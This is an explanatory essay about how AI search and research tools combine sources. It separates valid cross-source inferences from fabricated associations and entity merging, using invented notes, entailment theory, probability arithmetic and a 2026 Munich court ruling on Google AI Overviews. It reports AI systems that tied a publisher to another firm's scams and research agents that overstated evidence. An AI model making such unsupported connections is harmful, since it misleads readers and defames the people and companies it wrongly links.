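# Valid Inference and False Connection When AI Combines Sources

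## What does a model do when it combines sources?

A language model is a program that continues the text it receives, using patterns it learned from very large collections of writing. Search assistants and research tools now hand such a model dozens of web pages and ask for one answer. The answer often contains statements that none of the pages makes. Some of these follow from the pages taken together. Others connect people, companies or events that nothing on the pages connects. Three invented notes show the difference:

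- Note A: Port Ebble Ferries named Ana Quorle finance director on 1 March 2024.
- Note B: On 20 May 2024 the finance director of Port Ebble Ferries signed a charter with Norrick Freight.
- Note C: A court fined Ana Quorle for insider trading in 2019.

A model that has read all three might write any of these sentences:

- Claim 1: Quorle signed the charter.
- Claim 2: Someone whom a court had fined for insider trading signed the charter.
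- Claim 3: Norrick won the charter because of her past.

Each is a *cross-source claim*, which rests on two or more documents and appears in none of them. Claim 1 combines Notes A and B, but it also needs two extra facts, or *linking premises*, to connect them. Quorle must still have held the post on 20 May, and she must have held it alone. The two dates are less than twelve weeks apart, and companies seldom have two finance directors, so a reader can accept both premises with fair confidence. A *valid cross-source inference* is a claim that follows, with certainty or a stated probability, from the sources and supported linking premises. Formal accounts differ on how much certainty "follows" requires.

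Claim 2 also depends on the Ana Quorle in court and the Ana Quorle at the ferry company being the same person. The unusual name makes this more likely, but the notes give no age, address or earlier employer to compare. A model that states the claim as fact produces a *fabricated association*, a connection that no source states and no supported linking premise justifies. If the Quorles are two different women, the model has also committed *entity merging* by treating them as one person and attributing one woman's record to the other. The Munich judgment against Google illustrates the legal stakes of this kind of error. Claim 3 has no support, because no note gives a reason for the charter, and proving that the two Quorles are the same person would not supply one.

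### Three ways of combining sources

Claim 1 chains facts through a shared entity. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HotpotQA*, a widely used set of about 113,000 questions, largely around this operation. To find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader must first work out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then look up Yorke's birthday. *HotpotQA* calls Yorke the *bridge entity*. Another question in the set asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other names Wood as lead singer of Malfunkshun. Of 100 questions that the researchers classified by hand, 42 needed this type of chain.

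Those questions are easier than the Quorle case in one respect. The Malfunkshun paragraph states the linking premise by describing Wood as "later of Mother Love Bone". Yang and colleagues also paired their paragraphs through Wikipedia hyperlinks, which identify whom a name refers to. Notes A and C have no such link. Newer systems also depend on identifying entities correctly. *IndexRAG* (2026) describes a method that finds entities appearing in several documents and has a model write "bridging facts" about them before anyone asks a question. One example is the birthplace of the director of *Aylwin*, which neither source document supplies alone. A wrong match would put a false fact into the index. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describes a similar danger during search, where a mistaken bridge entity can lead the remaining searches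 to a coherent answer about the wrong subject.

Aggregation turns many findings into one conclusion. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, studied it with film reviews and clinical trials. If zⱼ stands for the finding of document j, for instance how favourable a review is, then the summary should convey roughly a weighted average:

z = (1/n) × (α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ)

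Here n is the number of documents and each α is the weight that a document deserves. The summary should also change with its inputs, so removing most of the negative reviews should make it more favourable. In one medical example, a trial report describes ibuprofen as twice as likely as acetaminophen to stop a child's migraine within two hours, and another calls it effective and well tolerated. The human reviewers judged the two trials together, writing that "low quality evidence from two small trials" pointed to a benefit.

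Aggregation also depends on linking premises. The findings must concern the same question and be independent of each other. Huang observes that several retrieved pages may all derive from one article. A weighted average also suits ratings and treatment effects better than the looser conclusions of a research report, where overstatement is harder to see. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call a claim *smoothed* when it draws a conclusion from aggregated evidence and some of that evidence supports at least part of it, but the whole claim is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. In their example, a report concluded that generating images token by token looked more promising than an architecture built around Stable Diffusion. One of the cited papers reported that its token-based model, Emu3, beat the Stable Diffusion model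 SDXL in human ratings, but a table in the same paper gave Emu3 the lower score on an automatic test.

Claim 3 explains one event by another. Two statements can both be true and closely related while neither explains the other. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) collects about 3,000 school exam questions that test whether one statement explains another. One question pairs the statement that the cerebellum coordinates movement and posture with the statement that the medulla oblongata regulates coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both describe what parts of the brain do, but the medulla's role does not explain the cerebellum's. Among pairs of true statements, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters recognised 85% of the real explanations but rejected only 64% of the false ones. The models in the study tended to accept pairs whose wording was close in meaning. Newer models may well do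 better, but the test shows why checking the individual facts cannot establish whether one explains another.

A single connecting word can create a false connection between statements. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), a catalogue of errors in machine-written summaries, has a separate category for wrong links between statements, including events in the wrong order. Huang notes that a plausible cause added to a reported event can be unsupported even when every name in the sentence is correct.

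### Supported by the sources, and true

A text *entails* a claim when the text, if true, makes the claim true or, in the looser sense common in language processing, very likely true. In *joint entailment* several documents do this together although none does it alone. Entailment leaves open whether the documents are right, so support and truth can come apart in both directions:

| Supported by the notes? | True? | Example |
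|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A report dates the charter to 20 May, as Note B does, and the parties did sign that day. |
| Yes | No | A report dates the charter to 20 May, but Note B contains a misprint and the parties signed on 21 May. |
| No | Yes | A report adds that Norrick owns nine barges. No note mentions barges, and Norrick does own nine. |
| No | No | A report adds that Norrick owns nine barges. No note mentions barges, and Norrick owns four. |

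Claim 2 could turn out to be true, but the three notes wouldn't support it. A correct guess is still a *fabricated association*, because "fabricated" describes how the model arrived at the connection.

Whether faithfulness or truth matters depends on the task. Huang imagines a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying the name is faithful to the passage but wrong if the user wants to know who holds the office today. It is right if the user asks who held the office according to the document. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) give the opposite case in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage. "Hallucination" usually means false or ungrounded output, and they argue that nobody can apply the term consistently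 without specifying which reference counts as true and how to resolve conflicts between sources.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states the two standards as rules. Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer fails if the reference text does not entail every claim in it. Under *factual correctness*, an answer fails only if the reference text contradicts one of its claims or if a specific claim, such as a date or a name, is false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference text therefore fails the first rule but passes the second.

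The choice of criterion changes measured results. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and compared these labels with automatic ones. Some of the automatic labels came from *models used as judges*, which are language models that receive an answer, a reference and a written criterion, and return a verdict. For most pairings of a judge with an answering model, replacing a faithfulness criterion with a correctness criterion brought the verdicts closer to the human labels. Their argument concerns general questions, and they accept that faithfulness is often the right target when a system must work from supplied evidence. Most cross-source claims fall into that second category, since the reader wants to know what the documents support.

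A claim can also lack support because the model misread its source or because it invented a detail, and these errors need different fixes. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) gives a model a short data brief about a place and sorts the model's claims by source and correctness. A wrong restaurant count is a misreading, because the brief lists 79 restaurants. A precise number of transit stations is an invention, because the brief doesn't mention transit. A neighbourhood name that is missing from the brief but correct for the coordinates counts as sound outside knowledge.

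### The systems, their training and their scores

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search step finds passages relevant to a question and places them in the model's input before the model writes. A *research agent* searches many times, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell such agents under the name "deep research", as *SurveyWeave* (2026) notes. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the agent to three actions: search, which returns titles, addresses and snippets; fetch, which returns the content of a page; and stop. The model then writes the report from the pages it has collected. If those pages lack information that the report's structure requires, the model may fill the gap from memory, which Yu and colleagues call *synthesis hallucination*. More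 searching closes some gaps but, as Liu and colleagues point out, does not help where the information must be inferred.

*Attribution* means linking a claim to the sources said to support it, usually with a citation. When a sentence combines two sources, Huang asks that the cited sources together support the whole sentence and that each citation contribute something.

Developers shape these habits after a model's initial training. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes one agent, DeepResearcher, that learned to search the live web from feedback on outcomes, without a scripted procedure. Such feedback may not check each connection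 in a report. According to the same survey, a report can score well on overall quality even if some of its citations cannot be verified.

A *checker* is a model that judges whether given documents support a claim. Its *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of real errors that it flags. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested several models on finding unfaithful sentences in summaries. DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 90.1% but a recall of only 21.3%, which means it missed almost four in five errors. Its F1 was 34.5%. GPT-5 had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 71.0%, for an F1 of 70.4%.

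### The cost of forbidding unstated claims

Forbidding a model to write anything that no source states, to avoid false connections, would also prevent valid inferences. A user who asked who signed the Norrick charter would get back Notes A and B and have to combine them without help. The model couldn't answer any *HotpotQA* question that needs two paragraphs, and a review of clinical trials could only list the trials.

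A ban on inference would remove supported sentences even from summaries of a single document. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from such summaries. In 61% of them, the document contained an equivalent of everything the sentence stated. Another 13% had no such equivalent but followed logically from the document. For example, one article reported that Eugene had received the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, and that Osaka's 2007 event had also gone ahead without one. The summary added that this was not the first such award. A ban would delete these inferred sentences, which make up more than one in six of those with full support. A further 9% needed outside knowledge, for instance that a green jacket in golf means a win at the Masters. Work that draws on many documents has more facts to connect, so a ban would probably remove a larger share of its supported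 sentences.

In some fields, the purpose of writing is to draw inferences. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) sorts statements in medical notes into five tiers: direct statement, paraphrase, inference, speculative overreach and contradiction. If a patient describes burning pain in the upper abdomen and takes antacids, the scheme counts a note of a "likely" peptic ulcer as supported. The same complaint fits reflux, so the judgment depends heavily on the word "likely". The scheme's example of overreach is a note that records a family history of diabetes after the patient has denied any family history. That is closer to a contradiction, so the scheme lacks an example of the difficult border between a reasonable inference and a guess. Summaries of conversations also need inference, because speakers leave out what they both know. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) uses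 the term *circumstantial inference* for summary content that fills such gaps from circumstantial evidence.

A ban would not stop every false connection either. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) examines summaries made entirely of sentences copied from the source. A copied sentence that begins with "but" or "also" can end up after a sentence it did not follow in the original, and readers then infer a relation that the source does not contain. Even without a linking word, many readers would infer Claim 2 from a report that printed Note C directly beneath Note B.

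## When does a claim follow from several sources taken together?

Whether the three notes *entail* Claim 2 depends on the definition of entailment. Logicians ask whether the claim could be false while the notes are true. Researchers in language processing have mostly asked whether an ordinary reader would conclude it from them.

### Logical consequence and readers' conclusions

Under the logical definition, a text entails a claim if the claim is true in every possible situation in which the text is true. Notes A and B do not entail Claim 1, because Quorle could have resigned in April and left a successor to sign. They do entail it when combined with the linking premises that she still held the post and that no one else did.

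The logical definition is strict about unstated facts but oddly permissive about contradictions. Korman, Mack and colleagues point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* that a contradictory text logically implies every claim, since no situation makes the text true. This matters to anyone who reads many web pages together. If one page dates the signing of the charter to 20 May and another to 21 May, the two together logically imply any unrelated claim, such as that Norrick owns nine barges.

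Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, proposed the looser definition that most later work adopted. They ran a competition in which programs judged whether one short text entailed another, called the hypothesis. A text entailed a hypothesis if people reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis was "most likely true". One text described a shootout at the Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis stated that he died in 1993. He could have died of his wounds a year later, but the organisers counted the pair as an entailment because the inference was very probable.

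Their instructions also let annotators assume some background knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive, but not what Yahoo had paid for Overture. Annotators were to ignore tense, because the text and the hypothesis might come from different dates. They also replaced pronouns with names where they could. These were sensible choices for a test of short passages, but they remove two of the hardest problems in combining sources. Ignoring tense avoids the question of whether Quorle still held her post in May, and filling in the names settles in advance which person each pronoun refers to.

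The looser sense is still current, as Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) remark in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*.

### Should linguists or readers decide?

The linguists Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to the looser definition in 2005. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, they wanted to limit how much world knowledge could enter an inference and to have annotators separate entailment from *implicature*, which is what a writer suggests without asserting it. "Most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died, but it would still be true if everyone had lived. Other implicatures come with particular words, such as the contrast that "but" suggests.

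Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that annotation should come naturally to people without training, and that programs should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. The abstract of a talk for Stanford's *Broad Area Colloquium* describes the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that requires. Given a sentence about Romano Prodi and George Bush meeting to discuss abolishing farm subsidies in Europe and the United States, a program should conclude that the United States has farm subsidies.

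Both camps preferred to call the task "inference" rather than "entailment". Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, would also have chosen "inference" if the field were starting again. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski find no formal consensus on the substance, but say the field has clearly drifted towards Manning's position, with large datasets that favour natural judgements over detailed rules.

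There is evidence for the linguists' worry. In *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems*, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) asked specialists in logic or linguistics to recheck 150 pairs that had been marked as entailments in a later round of the same challenge, with three specialists per pair. After weighing the answers, the two researchers accepted only 44 pairs as they stood. Another 64 needed an unstated but reasonable premise, and 42 failed. The most common error, found in 12 pairs, was to treat a claim as a fact. For example, one text reported a warning from the British Medical Association that mental health problems in children were rising, and the hypothesis stated the rise as a fact. In eight pairs, the error was to treat an intention as an event. For example, one text reported that Milan had allowed a footballer to leave in 1987, and the hypothesis stated that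 he did leave.

Manning's side can answer that readers have good reasons to believe some reported claims. In *Did It Happen?* (2012), de Marneffe, Manning and Potts asked people whether events in 642 news sentences had happened or would happen, and encouraged them to read naturally. Ten people judged each sentence, using labels that ranged from certain to possible both for events happening and for events not happening. For 78% of the sentences, at least six of the ten chose the same label. So readers' judgements have a pattern, even though they draw on more than the meanings of words. If the *New York Times* printed that a company said its chairman had resigned, readers would infer that he had. They would trust the same words less from a source known for disinformation.

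A report that combines sources can use the medical association's warning without choosing between these views. It can attribute the claim by saying that the association warned of a rise. If it drops the attribution, it relies on the further premise that the association is right, and a reader can ask what supports that premise.

Korman and colleagues also define entailment in terms of a typical reader. They say a text entails a claim if that reader would be *justified* in inferring it, whether or not the reader would actually infer it. For example, a text that describes a man enjoying a relaxing bath entails that he has no morbid fear of bathing, even if no reader ever thinks of this. Under this definition, Claim 2 does not follow from the notes, though many people might infer it, because a shared name alone gives them too little reason.

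The definition also depends on the group of readers. Chemists, unlike other readers, can work out the formula for "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate" from the name alone. A model writing for the general public may therefore need to state a linking premise that it could omit for specialists.

Unlike logical consequence, entailment in this sense can also be lost when more text is added. Korman and colleagues illustrate this with a passage in which a tree "was happy", followed by "But not really". The same can happen when sources are combined. If a fourth note reported that Quorle left Port Ebble Ferries on 10 May, Claim 1 would lose its support even though Notes A and B had not changed. A model that stops searching after Note B may therefore make a reasonable inference that one more page would defeat.

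### The premises that join sources

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis asked their experts to write down any missing premise. Doing the same for cross-source claims makes much of the dispute over definitions easier to handle. Once the linking premises are written down, a reader can use logic to check whether the conclusion follows from them, and weigh the evidence to decide whether to believe each one. Most linking premises concern identity, time, uniqueness, scope, general rules or cause.

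An *identity* premise asserts that two names or descriptions refer to the same person or thing. Note B never names Quorle, so Claim 1 depends on her being the person the note calls "the finance director". The premises about time and uniqueness together establish that. Claim 2 depends on all of this and on the two Quorles being the same person. That match is unproven, but one could estimate its probability from data on how rare the name is. Claim 3 refers to "her past", so it depends on the same unproven match.

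Combining sources from different dates also requires a premise about *time*, that a fact true at the date of one source was also true at the date of the other. A birthplace never changes, a directorship usually lasts years, and a share price can change within a second. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis found six pairs in which the original annotators had treated the past as the present. In one, the text reported that a Dutch coalition of three parties had collapsed, and the hypothesis stated that three parties form a coalition government. Claims 1 and 2 both require Quorle's appointment to have lasted until the signing. The fine's age does not weaken Claim 2, because a fine from 2019 remains part of someone's record unless a court overturns it. The dates in Claim 3 are in the order any causal claim requires, but the fine also came before everything else the company did in 2024.

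*Uniqueness* allows the step from "a finance director signed" to "this finance director signed". The phrase "the finance director" in Note B suggests that there was only one. If two people shared the job, Notes A and B would leave Claim 1 at roughly even odds. Claims 2 and 3 would be weakened equally, since both assume that Quorle dealt with the charter.

Sources can agree on names and dates and still differ in *scope*, meaning the population, place or part of an organisation that each one covers. In an example from the challenge data of Dagan and colleagues, a text describing Time Warner as the largest media and internet company does not entail that it is the world's largest company. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis rejected a subtler inference, from a text about the losses from catastrophic floods to a claim about flooding in general. Claim 1 follows only if "Port Ebble Ferries" means the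 same legal company in both notes, not a parent in one and a subsidiary in the other. Claim 2 repeats the wording of Note C and keeps its scope, but Claim 3 is broader, because "her past" covers far more than one fine.

People often rely on *general rules* without noticing. One text in the rechecked set reported that Carl Smith's parents consented on 8 August to doctors turning off his life support, and the hypothesis stated that he died on 8 August. The experts supplied two premises, that turning off such a machine always kills the patient and that the doctors acted on the day of the consent. The first is a rule and the second is a particular fact, and neither is certain. Claim 1 also depends on a rule, since people accept that Quorle was still in post because finance directors seldom leave within twelve weeks. Such a rule makes a claim only probable, and direct evidence, such as a resignation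 notice, overrides it. For Claim 2, the rule that very rare names seldom belong to two people in the same industry could help if someone had shown that the name was very rare. Claim 3 would need something like a rule that freight companies win charters from directors with a criminal or regulatory record, which no sensible reader would accept.

Only Claim 3 needs a premise about cause. Evidence for that premise would have to show that the charter would probably have gone elsewhere without the fine. Minutes of a meeting in which Norrick threatened to publicise the fine would be relevant, as would a better offer that Quorle rejected without giving a reason. More detail about the court case or the charter would not help.

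People will still disagree about which premises to allow. One text in the rechecked set described Philip Morris as the group that makes Marlboro cigarettes, and the hypothesis was that it owns the brand. Two experts answered yes, on the condition that making something involves owning the brand, while the third answered no because making something does not involve that. All three identified the same missing premise and disagreed only about whether to grant it. Evidence about who owns the brand could settle that disagreement.

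### Relations that do not chain

Identity is transitive. If the finance director is Quorle, and Quorle is the woman in the court record, then the finance director is the woman in the court record. "Is older than" and "is located in" are also transitive. Many other relations are not, but a model that joins sources through a shared middle term may treat them as if they were.

Correlation is a clear case because the possible error has an exact size. Suppose that one study finds a correlation of r between A and B, and another finds a correlation of s between B and C. The correlation between A and C then lies somewhere in this range:

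rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

To explain the formula geometrically, we can represent each variable as an arrow and the correlation of two variables as the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. If the arrows for A and C are each about 53 degrees from B's, they may point in the same direction, which gives a correlation of 1 between A and C, or they may lie on opposite sides of B's, about 106 degrees apart, which gives −0.28.

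| A with B | B with C | Possible range for A with C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.28 to 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 to 1.00 |

Correlations of 0.6 between A and B and between B and C would count as strong in much of social science, yet they do not determine whether A and C are positively or negatively related. If the two known correlations, r and s, are positive, A and C are guaranteed to correlate positively only when r² + s² exceeds 1, so two equal correlations must each exceed about 0.71. An exam with two equally variable halves whose marks are uncorrelated falls exactly on that limit, because the total correlates at about 0.71 with each half.

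Even this range assumes all three correlations describe the same population. If one study measured schoolchildren in Norway and the other measured pensioners in Japan, the range need not contain the correlation between A and C in either group. Suppose every resident of a nursing home is over 80. Most people over 80 live in their own homes, but it would clearly be wrong to conclude that most of the nursing home's residents do. A model can make the same mistake less visibly when it applies a national figure to the patients of one clinic.

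Even within one population, A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C overall. Exercise makes people hungrier, and hunger makes them eat more, which adds weight. But exercise also burns energy, which may outweigh the effect of eating more, so it does not follow that exercise adds weight. An effect may also be too small to cause the next one. A drug may lower blood pressure, and lower blood pressure may prevent strokes, but the drug will prevent none if it lowers blood pressure too little. Literature-based discovery searches published papers for chains of this kind and uses them to propose hypotheses for testing. Presenting such a hypothesis as a finding would fabricate an association unless evidence also supported the claim that A causes C.

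Korman and colleagues show that entailment, in their reader-based sense, does not always hold across a chain of steps either. Each line of a long proof may follow so obviously from the line before that a reader could justifiably infer it, yet the same reader could not justifiably infer the theorem from the axioms alone. The steps in their example are certain, and the difficulty is in seeing how they lead from the axioms to the theorem. With ordinary evidence, each step is also somewhat uncertain, and the uncertainty grows with each step.

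### How doubt adds up

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, asks what a person should think about the conclusion of a valid argument when the premises seem true but are not certain. Adams and Levine define the *uncertainty* of a statement as the probability that it is false. It follows from probability theory that the uncertainty of the conclusion in a deductively sound inference cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Ernest Adams and Patrick Suppes both published results of this kind in the 1960s.

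If the argument is valid, the conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of each premise's probability of being false. So if four premises are each 95% probable, each has a 5% chance of being false. These chances add up to 20%, so the conclusion is at least 80% probable.

| Premises, each 95% probable | Guaranteed minimum for the conclusion | Probability that all are true, if independent |
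|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | about 90% |
| 4 | 80% | about 81% |
| 10 | 50% | about 60% |
| 20 | 0% | about 36% |

The minimum applies to the worst case, in which no two premises are false together and any false premise makes the conclusion false. The actual figure may be higher, because some errors do not affect the conclusion. For example, Claim 1 is unaffected if the date of Quorle's appointment is misprinted by a week in Note A.

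Claim 1 rests on about four premises: Note A is accurate, Note B is accurate, Quorle stayed in post, and she held it alone. If each is 95% likely, Claim 1 is at least 80% likely. Claim 2 also requires that Note C is accurate and that the two Quorles are the same person. If those are 95% and 60% likely, the minimum falls to 35%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that one doubtful premise can matter more than all the others combined. Checking the ferry company's appointment a second time would barely improve Claim 2, whereas finding the age or former employer of the woman in court could settle it.

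The calculation requires accurate estimates of middling probabilities, which language models seem to have trouble giving. Kamath and colleagues collected 210 everyday inferences, such as inferring from a drought that the crops died or that the water became contaminated, and had 25 to 30 people rate how likely each one was. They gave the same inferences to eight models that reason in writing before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The models roughly matched people on inferences people rated very likely or very unlikely, but seldom gave a middling score, even where people did. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget did not significantly change their scores.

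The study measured whether the estimates agreed with people's, not whether they were correct, and people also varied most on the middling cases. Newer models may do better. But the tendency would be harmful in a chain. A model that treated an identity that was 60% likely as 95% certain would raise the apparent minimum for Claim 2 from 35% to 70%, so a sentence that needed a warning would look fairly safe.

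An inference can be good without being valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* contrasts valid arguments with ones whose premises make a conclusion highly likely without guaranteeing it, as when someone sees a thousand white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Here the step from premises to conclusion adds uncertainty, so the sum of the premises' uncertainties is no longer an upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty unless someone states the missing generalisation as a premise and counts its uncertainty too.

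### Can a careful writer believe every sentence but not the whole?

Philosophers disagree about what this arithmetic means for belief. *Multi-premise closure* is the intuitive principle that if a person justifiably believes each of several premises and correctly deduces a conclusion from them, they justifiably believe the conclusion. The best-known difficulty for it is David Makinson's *preface paradox*, from 1965. An author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes, as long books do. Closure implies that the author should also believe that the book contains none.

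It seems reasonable for an author to admit that a book probably contains errors. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each 99% probable, the probability that all are true is about 5%. Critics of closure, such as Henry Kyburg, conclude that a person can rationally accept each claim and still reject their conjunction. On this view, belief requires a high probability, and each added premise can lower the probability that all of them are true. Similarly, in the lottery paradox, it is reasonable to believe that any given ticket in a large lottery will lose, but not that every ticket will. Adams and Levine note that the paradox depends on the large number of premises, because their theorem shows that a conclusion validly drawn from a few nearly certain premises can be only slightly less probable than they are.

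Defenders of closure reply that deduction would be much less useful without it. People extend their knowledge by combining things they learned separately, and they criticise each other by showing that accepted premises lead to an unacceptable result. Such criticism would have no force if someone could accept every premise, admit that the argument was valid and still decline the conclusion. Some defenders, including Timothy Williamson, hold that knowledge is not simply high probability, so knowledge of a conclusion can survive even when many small risks add up. Others say that the author in the paradox only regards each sentence of the book as very likely, without fully believing it.

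Korman and colleagues treat lotteries similarly. "John entered a million-ticket raffle" makes it overwhelmingly likely that John lost, but they deny that the text entails this, since nothing in it rules out his ticket winning. A reader may infer only that he *probably* lost. That restriction avoids the lottery paradox, but it helps less with the preface paradox, where the author has specific evidence for each claim and not just favourable odds.

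Both camps can accept the theorem about uncertainty, because their disagreement is about what counts as belief or knowledge. For a model that combines sources, the critics' caution is safer, because the model's premises come from web pages of uneven quality and seldom count as knowledge in the defenders' demanding sense. The model can still draw conclusions if it words them to reflect the accumulated doubt. This is why the definition of a valid cross-source inference allows a claim to follow with a stated probability. For example, the sources may support "Quorle very probably signed the charter" but not quite "Quorle signed the charter."

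### Ten articles, one witness

More sources can also reduce doubt if they independently confirm the same premise. Suppose a premise starts at even odds, and a report is four times as likely to appear if the premise is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Three independent reports raise them to 64 to 1, or about 98%, because each one multiplies the odds by four.

Three articles copied from one report leave the odds at 4 to 1. The copies would have appeared whether the report was right or wrong, so they add no evidence about the claim. Huang warns that several retrieved pages may all derive from one article. A model that counts each of those pages as separate evidence can reach 98% confidence when the evidence supports only 80%.

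A source that copies another can still add evidence. An editor who telephones the company before reprinting a story adds some independent evidence, and a copy can show that the model did not misread a damaged page. Sources are independent only if they could have gone wrong separately. Two newspapers with different owners fail this test if both relied on the same press release, and two scientific papers fail it, at least in part, if both analysed the same patients. De Marneffe and colleagues point out that "United Widget said" in a news sentence marks the source of the evidence. Ten newspapers that print this phrase about the same statement may together show that the company made it, but the only evidence that the statement is true is still the company's word.

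A common source weakens the case when several pages repeat one fact, but it can slightly strengthen a conclusion that needs several facts at once. Suppose a conclusion depends on two premises, each 95% probable. If they come from separate reports with independent errors, the probability that both are true is about 90%. If they come from a single report that is either wholly right or wholly wrong, the probability stays at 95%.

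Even independent confirmation supports only the premise it confirms. If twelve court reporters had each attended the hearing and written that a judge fined Ana Quorle, there would be no reasonable doubt about the fine, but Claim 2 would still depend on whether she was the Ana Quorle who worked for Port Ebble Ferries.

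## How does a model merge two people or companies into one?

When a model merges two people or companies into one, the error often begins with a shared or similar name. Each source may be accurate about its own subject, and the error appears only when the model combines them. In May 2026 a German court examined such an error claim by claim.

### The Munich judgment

The case concerned AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. A Munich publishing house and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history, sued Google. The publishing house has twelve imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". On 20 January 2026 that search produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop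 as known for dubious business practices. Six days later another overview reported "indications of scams". Both listed typical features of the alleged scam and included advice on what to do about it. The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled on the case (26 O 869/26) on 28 May.

The overviews also linked the publishers to other companies, named in brackets. The court's published text blanks out most of these names, but one fragment, "SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH", suggests that one of the companies sells search-engine services. Some of the accusations would fit such a company better than a publisher. According to the second overview, the shop cited phone calls that never took place and then billed customers for "company entries" and "premium gold packages".

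The first source listed for the overview was a law firm's article that had a title beginning "Beware of" and did not mention the publishers. The court found that the claim about phone calls clearly came from this article, and that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other business. The lawyers may well have been right about the company they were warning against. A reader who followed the link would have found the accusation made against that company.

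The court did not establish how the system combined these pages. One plausible explanation is that the word "scam" in the search brought up warnings about scams, and the model then presented them as information about the company in the query.

Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information automatically. It said users could see from the links that the summary was based on outside pages, and that they knew not to trust AI text blindly. It did not accept that the publishers had no connection with the other companies. It also pointed to reviews in which customers complained of undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and changes of name and web address.

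The court held Google directly liable because the overviews were its own statements. They had their own wording and structure and, above all, made claims that the linked pages did not contain. The court observed that Google could have compared the overviews with those pages. Links do not excuse a false statement that readers can understand without opening them. The court also noted that the publishers could not have sued the linked websites over statements they had never made. Victims of fabricated associations are often in this position, because no source contains an error for its author to correct.

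| Claim about the publishers | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| They run scams or are known for dubious practices | Prohibited | This was an opinion, but it rested on a false connection |
| They are connected with the other companies | Prohibited | A sworn statement denied it, and Google offered no real evidence against that |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Prohibited | The reviews complained of poor service, not of subscriptions taken out unknowingly |
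| The publishing house bills people after phone calls that never happened | Prohibited | The cited article concerns a different company |
| They demand money from customers who have paid, switch names, withhold paid digital content and ignore enquiries | Prohibited | Google did not show that this was true, and reviews by unknown users were not enough |
| They work with a certain debt collector | Not prohibited | The claim was not damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and the publishers had not disproved it |
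| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | Not prohibited | Neither overview contained this claim |

Entity merging does not explain every row. Some of the complaints about payments and customer service may have come from reviews of the publishers themselves. For those complaints, the court objected to the lack of proof.

The last row concerns connections that a text only suggests. The court held that it could prohibit a claim made "between the lines" only if the claim was factual and the text forced it on readers. By that test, printing Note C, about the insider-trading fine, directly beneath Note B, about the charter, would assert that the two Quorles are the same woman only if readers could hardly conclude anything else.

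The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, and a search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. Later overviews included an explicit warning not to confuse the company with a dubious one mentioned in similar contexts. The system could therefore distinguish the two companies, which its earlier answers had failed to do, but when a system's output varies, a correct answer on one day is weak evidence that it has stopped making an error. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not given a binding undertaking and the old claims might return.

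This was an interim injunction, based on provisional evidence rather than a full trial. It was enforceable immediately. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), so a higher court may take a different view.

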